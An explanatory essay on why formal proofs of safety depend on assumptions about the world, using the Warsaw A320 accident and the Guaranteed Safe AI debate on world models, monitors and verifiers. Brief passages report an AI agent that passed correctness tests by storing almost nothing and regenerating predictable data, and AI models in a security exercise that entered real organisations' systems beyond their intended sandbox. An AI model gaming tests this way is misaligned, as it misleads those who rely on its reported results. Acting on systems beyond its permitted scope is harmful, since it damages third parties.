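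If the assumptions in E are true and the computer meets its specification S, then the requirement R is met, whatever else the building contains. An omission can therefore do harm only if it makes one of the assumptions false, as a full car does here, or if it concerns something R doesn't cover. For example, a lift that stops level with a burning floor still meets R. To prove that nothing important was left out, someone would have to prove that every assumption in E is true and that R covers everything people care about.

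Jackson doubted that anyone could be certain of E. Engineers have built computers so carefully that a programmer can treat the manual as exact, but any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He advised engineers to use a few terms in their descriptions that people can recognise reliably, and to write down how to recognise each one. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thinks this mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down a definition of "shut".

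### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down in Warsaw in heavy rain, and for nine seconds its computers did not detect that it had landed. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger.

Besides wheel brakes, an A320 has ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in flight, so the computers keep both locked until the aircraft is on the ground. The computers have to infer from other measurements that it has landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would deploy only if each main landing gear had a load of at least 6,300 kg on its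 shock absorber, or if each had a wheel speed above 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if the load condition was met.

Jackson's formula fits the spoilers as follows:

- R: the spoilers can deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- S: the computer lets them deploy if and only if it detects enough load on both main gears or enough speed at both.
- E: the aircraft is on the ground if and only if one of these signs is present.

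R follows immediately from E and S, but E was false that afternoon. The crew had heard reports of sudden changes in the wind, so they came in fast. At 50 feet they were flying at 159 knots, nearly 30 knots above the normal speed for the aircraft's weight, and the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit. The right wheels touched the runway 770 m from its start. The left gear registered a load 755 m later, with 1,275 m of runway remaining.

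Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, leaving only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed 12.6 tonnes between them. The wheels were not turning fast enough either, because the tyres were skidding on a film of water. Accepting either of the two signs did not help here, because a wheel that carries little weight also skids more easily, and so both signs failed together.

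The Polish commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the aircraft's design limited what the crew could do. The pilots could not override the lock, and the commission asked Airbus to consider adding an override. Leyman prefers not to single out one cause. He estimates that the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 m if the spoilers and brakes had worked without delay, after about 2,350 m if the tyres had gripped, and after 2,225 m if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind. The runway was 2,800 m long, so any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on it, although the first would have left only 55 m.

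The braking logic also depended on an assumption about how fast pilots would land. Leyman calculates that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots when they expected sudden changes in wind, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left 3. An engineer who had written "pilots will land no more than 23 knots too fast" into E could have checked it against both manuals.

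Peter Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, prompted partly by the accident, translates the flight manual's description of the brakes into formal logic. This helped to identify ambiguities and gaps in the description, which is the benefit Smith granted to attempts at proof. A precisely written assumption gives a pilot or a tyre engineer something to object to, but the objection has to come from their knowledge of flying or tyres.

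### Why a larger model does not settle the question

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that a model is complete. Certifying this would require showing that the model represents every condition that could change the outcome. That is a claim about what lies outside the model, so reasoning inside the model cannot establish it. Airbus could add standing water to its model of a landing, but someone would then have to show that the larger model was complete.

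Testing a system in the real world avoids the need for a model, but some conditions are too rare, costly or dangerous to test, and others have not arisen yet. A proof can show that the program works in every case allowed by a formal description of the world, but that description is another model, which may also leave something out. The world also keeps changing, sometimes in response to the system.

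In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. The agent made the program about six times as fast by having it store almost nothing. The test data were predictable, so the program could regenerate each value on request, and it passed every correctness test. The requirement did not include keeping whatever data customers give the program, and the tests modelled customers' data as predictable. Both faults are easy to fix now. Random test data would expose this trick, but they would not show what happens when the power fails halfway through saving a file.

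Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception when people fix both the requirement and the relevant world in advance. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256, so that 200 plus 100 gives 44. A computer can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. If the requirement covers only the sums, and the model is the circuit's logic, nothing important can be missing. But someone buying the physical chip may also care whether it is fast enough, how much power it uses or whether it still works when hot. Each of these needs a larger model, which could itself be incomplete.

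Other cases come close to this one. In checking a mathematical proof, the formal system is the relevant world, although someone could still have translated the original conjecture into it wrongly. A programmer who speeds up an existing program can use its behaviour as the requirement. This settles many details that nobody wrote down, but it also makes any errors in the old program part of the requirement.

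AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the qualification problem, which John McCarthy described in 1977. It is the problem of listing every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has oars, the oars are not broken, the boat does not leak, and so on with no obvious end. McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning that assumes nothing will prevent the crossing unless there is reason to think otherwise. This lets a program reach a decision, but it does not prove that the crossing will succeed, because the discovery of a leak can overturn the conclusion.

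AI agents can also act on a false assumption about where they are. Krentsel and colleagues describe three cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026. The Claude models in these tests were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They got into the real systems of three organisations and treated these as part of the exercise.

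### Can an abstraction be exactly true?

In a direct reply to Smith, Ladkin also accepts that nobody can be sure a drug pump or a warning radar matches its users' intentions, but he denies that this is true of every system. In his view, Smith treats all models like a scale model of an aircraft, which is a separate object that resembles the real one in some ways and not in others. Many abstractions are different. The statement that a bowl contains five oranges leaves out their weight and colour, but it can be exactly true of a real bowl.

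Ladkin's other main argument goes back to the philosopher George Berkeley. John Locke was understood to say that people perceive only ideas in their own minds, which resemble things in the world. Berkeley replied that people who perceived only ideas could never find out whether those ideas resembled anything. Ladkin argues similarly that if programmers knew the world only through a model, they could not tell a model of an aircraft from a model of a turnip. Since they can, they must have some direct access to the world, so in some cases they could describe it directly in the specification, without a model.

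Some requirements can be proved. Mathematicians can state exactly what a program that calculates a mathematical function must do. To allow for broken chips, the engineer can prove that "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". This is useful because, if the answer is wrong, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer and not a programmer. A system with human operators can have a requirement of the form "if the operators follow their instructions, the system will do X".

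These arguments refute the claim that nobody can compare a model with the world, since engineers do so whenever they measure a robot's stopping distance. They are less effective against the argument by Krentsel and colleagues, because a statement can be exactly true and still not be enough. Someone can count five oranges correctly and still break a shelf by putting them on it, if it can hold only the weight of four. Conditional requirements have a similar limit. Engineers might well have been able to prove "If the pilots keep to the limits, the aircraft will stop on the runway" for the A320, but the proof would not have protected passengers whose pilots exceeded those limits.

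The philosopher James Fetzer builds on Smith's account. He treats a specification as a model of a problem and a program as a model of a possible solution. A high-level programming language, the kind most programmers use, models an abstract machine, while a low-level language models a physical one. A proof about a program written in a high-level language therefore describes an abstract machine that never overheats, and the real computer may behave differently. In Jackson's formula, the proof assumes that the machine meets S, which is also partly a claim about the physical world. Ladkin's clause about failed hardware keeps the proof valid when that claim is false, but it doesn't prevent the hardware from failing.

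### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to use this kind of reasoning for AI systems, including ones more capable than people. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three parts, which correspond closely to Jackson's:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
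- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Despite its name, it plays the part of Jackson's requirement.
- The verifier produces a proof or other guarantee that the AI system will satisfy the specification, according to the world model. Other people can check it.

The guarantee could be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a proven upper limit on the chance that it won't, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as computing time increases.

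Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A driverless car's safe record may also become a poor guide to its future safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An engineer's model of a bridge still leaves out most of the world, which suggests that a model can be very useful without being complete.

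*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to "overapproximate" these effects, meaning that it allows for more possibilities than can really happen. The model does not have to be exact. Nora Ammann, a co-author, explains the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that predicts a temperature of exactly 43 degrees will usually be wrong. One that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 can be right every time, and that may be enough for a safety proof.

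The warehouse robot's simple model predicts that it will stop within 0.5 m, but with a normal load it needs 0.56 m on average. Suppose the engineers assume only that it always stops within 0.8 m. It travels 0.1 m between checks, so they can prove that it will never hit a shelf if it brakes whenever a shelf is less than 0.9 m away. But if spilled oil reduces its deceleration to 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.1 m to stop, and the proof no longer applies. The engineers could assume 1.2 m instead, but the robot would then have to brake earlier at every shelf to allow for a rare spill. An assumption that covered every imaginable floor would be true, but they could prove almost nothing from it about a moving robot.

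Ammann also relies on safeguards outside the proof, including a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The verifier could approve the system for only a short period, after which the system would shut down unless it passed verification again.

### Critics, replies and results

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, Andrew Dickson argues that such guarantees apply to simplified representations and not to the world itself. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but none that it would land safely or that a transistor would not fail. He also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair, because the specification can include probabilities of harm.

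Ammann's main answer is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that people can inspect and improve them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that they will be good enough. Her example of a workable abstraction is a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat many people. But as she acknowledges, nobody had certified a limit on the error, so the robot is evidence that a simulation can be accurate enough to be useful, but not that anyone can guarantee its accuracy.

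One critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The critic approves of monitoring but says it would be unnecessary if the guarantee were real. Ammann could fairly reply that the guarantee depends on a condition, which the monitor checks. However, monitoring only helps if it detects the problem in time and there is still something safe to do, such as stopping a robot. That isn't always possible. For example, nobody can recall a message that a person has already read and acted on.

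People are the hardest case for the programme, whose supporters want it to handle AI systems that could manipulate anyone who talks to them. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. Engineers can defend a limit on a robot's stopping distance with measurements and physics, but the only obviously safe assumption about how a person will respond to a message is that they might do anything, and very little follows from that assumption.

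Gödel's completeness theorem, which some supporters appeal to, states that whatever follows logically from a set of assumptions has a proof, but it doesn't help to find the assumptions. If a lift is safe only because of some fact that nobody has listed, its safety doesn't follow from the listed assumptions and can't be proved from them.

The approach has few results so far. Its main successes are in software, where the model is a well-defined computer. Krentsel and colleagues cite proofs for real systems such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Among physical systems, the closest result as of 2026 is probably the guarantee of about 96% that Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap gave for a small wheeled robot. It has all three parts, but its "world" is a detailed simulator. By early 2025, funders including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple then worked, were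 paying for projects that should test the approach better.

Ammann expects AI to help build larger models and prove more about them. Proofs will probably take much less work with AI, which may also suggest assumptions that people have missed. Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable AI to find the common, well-documented omissions but to miss rare conditions and unusual combinations that aren't in the data. Finding each further omission might then take more work than the last. There is little evidence yet for either forecast.

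### What the two sides disagree about

Dalrymple and colleagues would agree that a proof is only as reliable as its world model. Their definition requires the model to cover every relevant effect, but the verifier cannot check this because it works inside the model. Critics mostly accept that proofs are worthwhile for an adder or an operating system.

They disagree about how many other systems have assumptions that are cautious enough to be true but strong enough to prove something useful. Such assumptions exist for a lift, whose builders control the shaft and can limit the load. They probably exist for a robot in a closed warehouse, if someone keeps the floor clean and people out. For a driverless car in a city, the assumptions would have to cover roadworks, power cuts and pedestrians knocked into its path by other cars. Nobody has yet proposed a plausible list for an AI system that gives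 advice to millions of people.

Experience could resolve this disagreement, but more logic won't. Supporters would have a strong case if they published the assumptions for a system that operates among the public, and monitors then detected no serious violation over several years of use. Critics would have a strong case if monitors kept detecting violations that nobody had anticipated, or if engineers had to make the assumptions so cautious that the system was no longer worth using.
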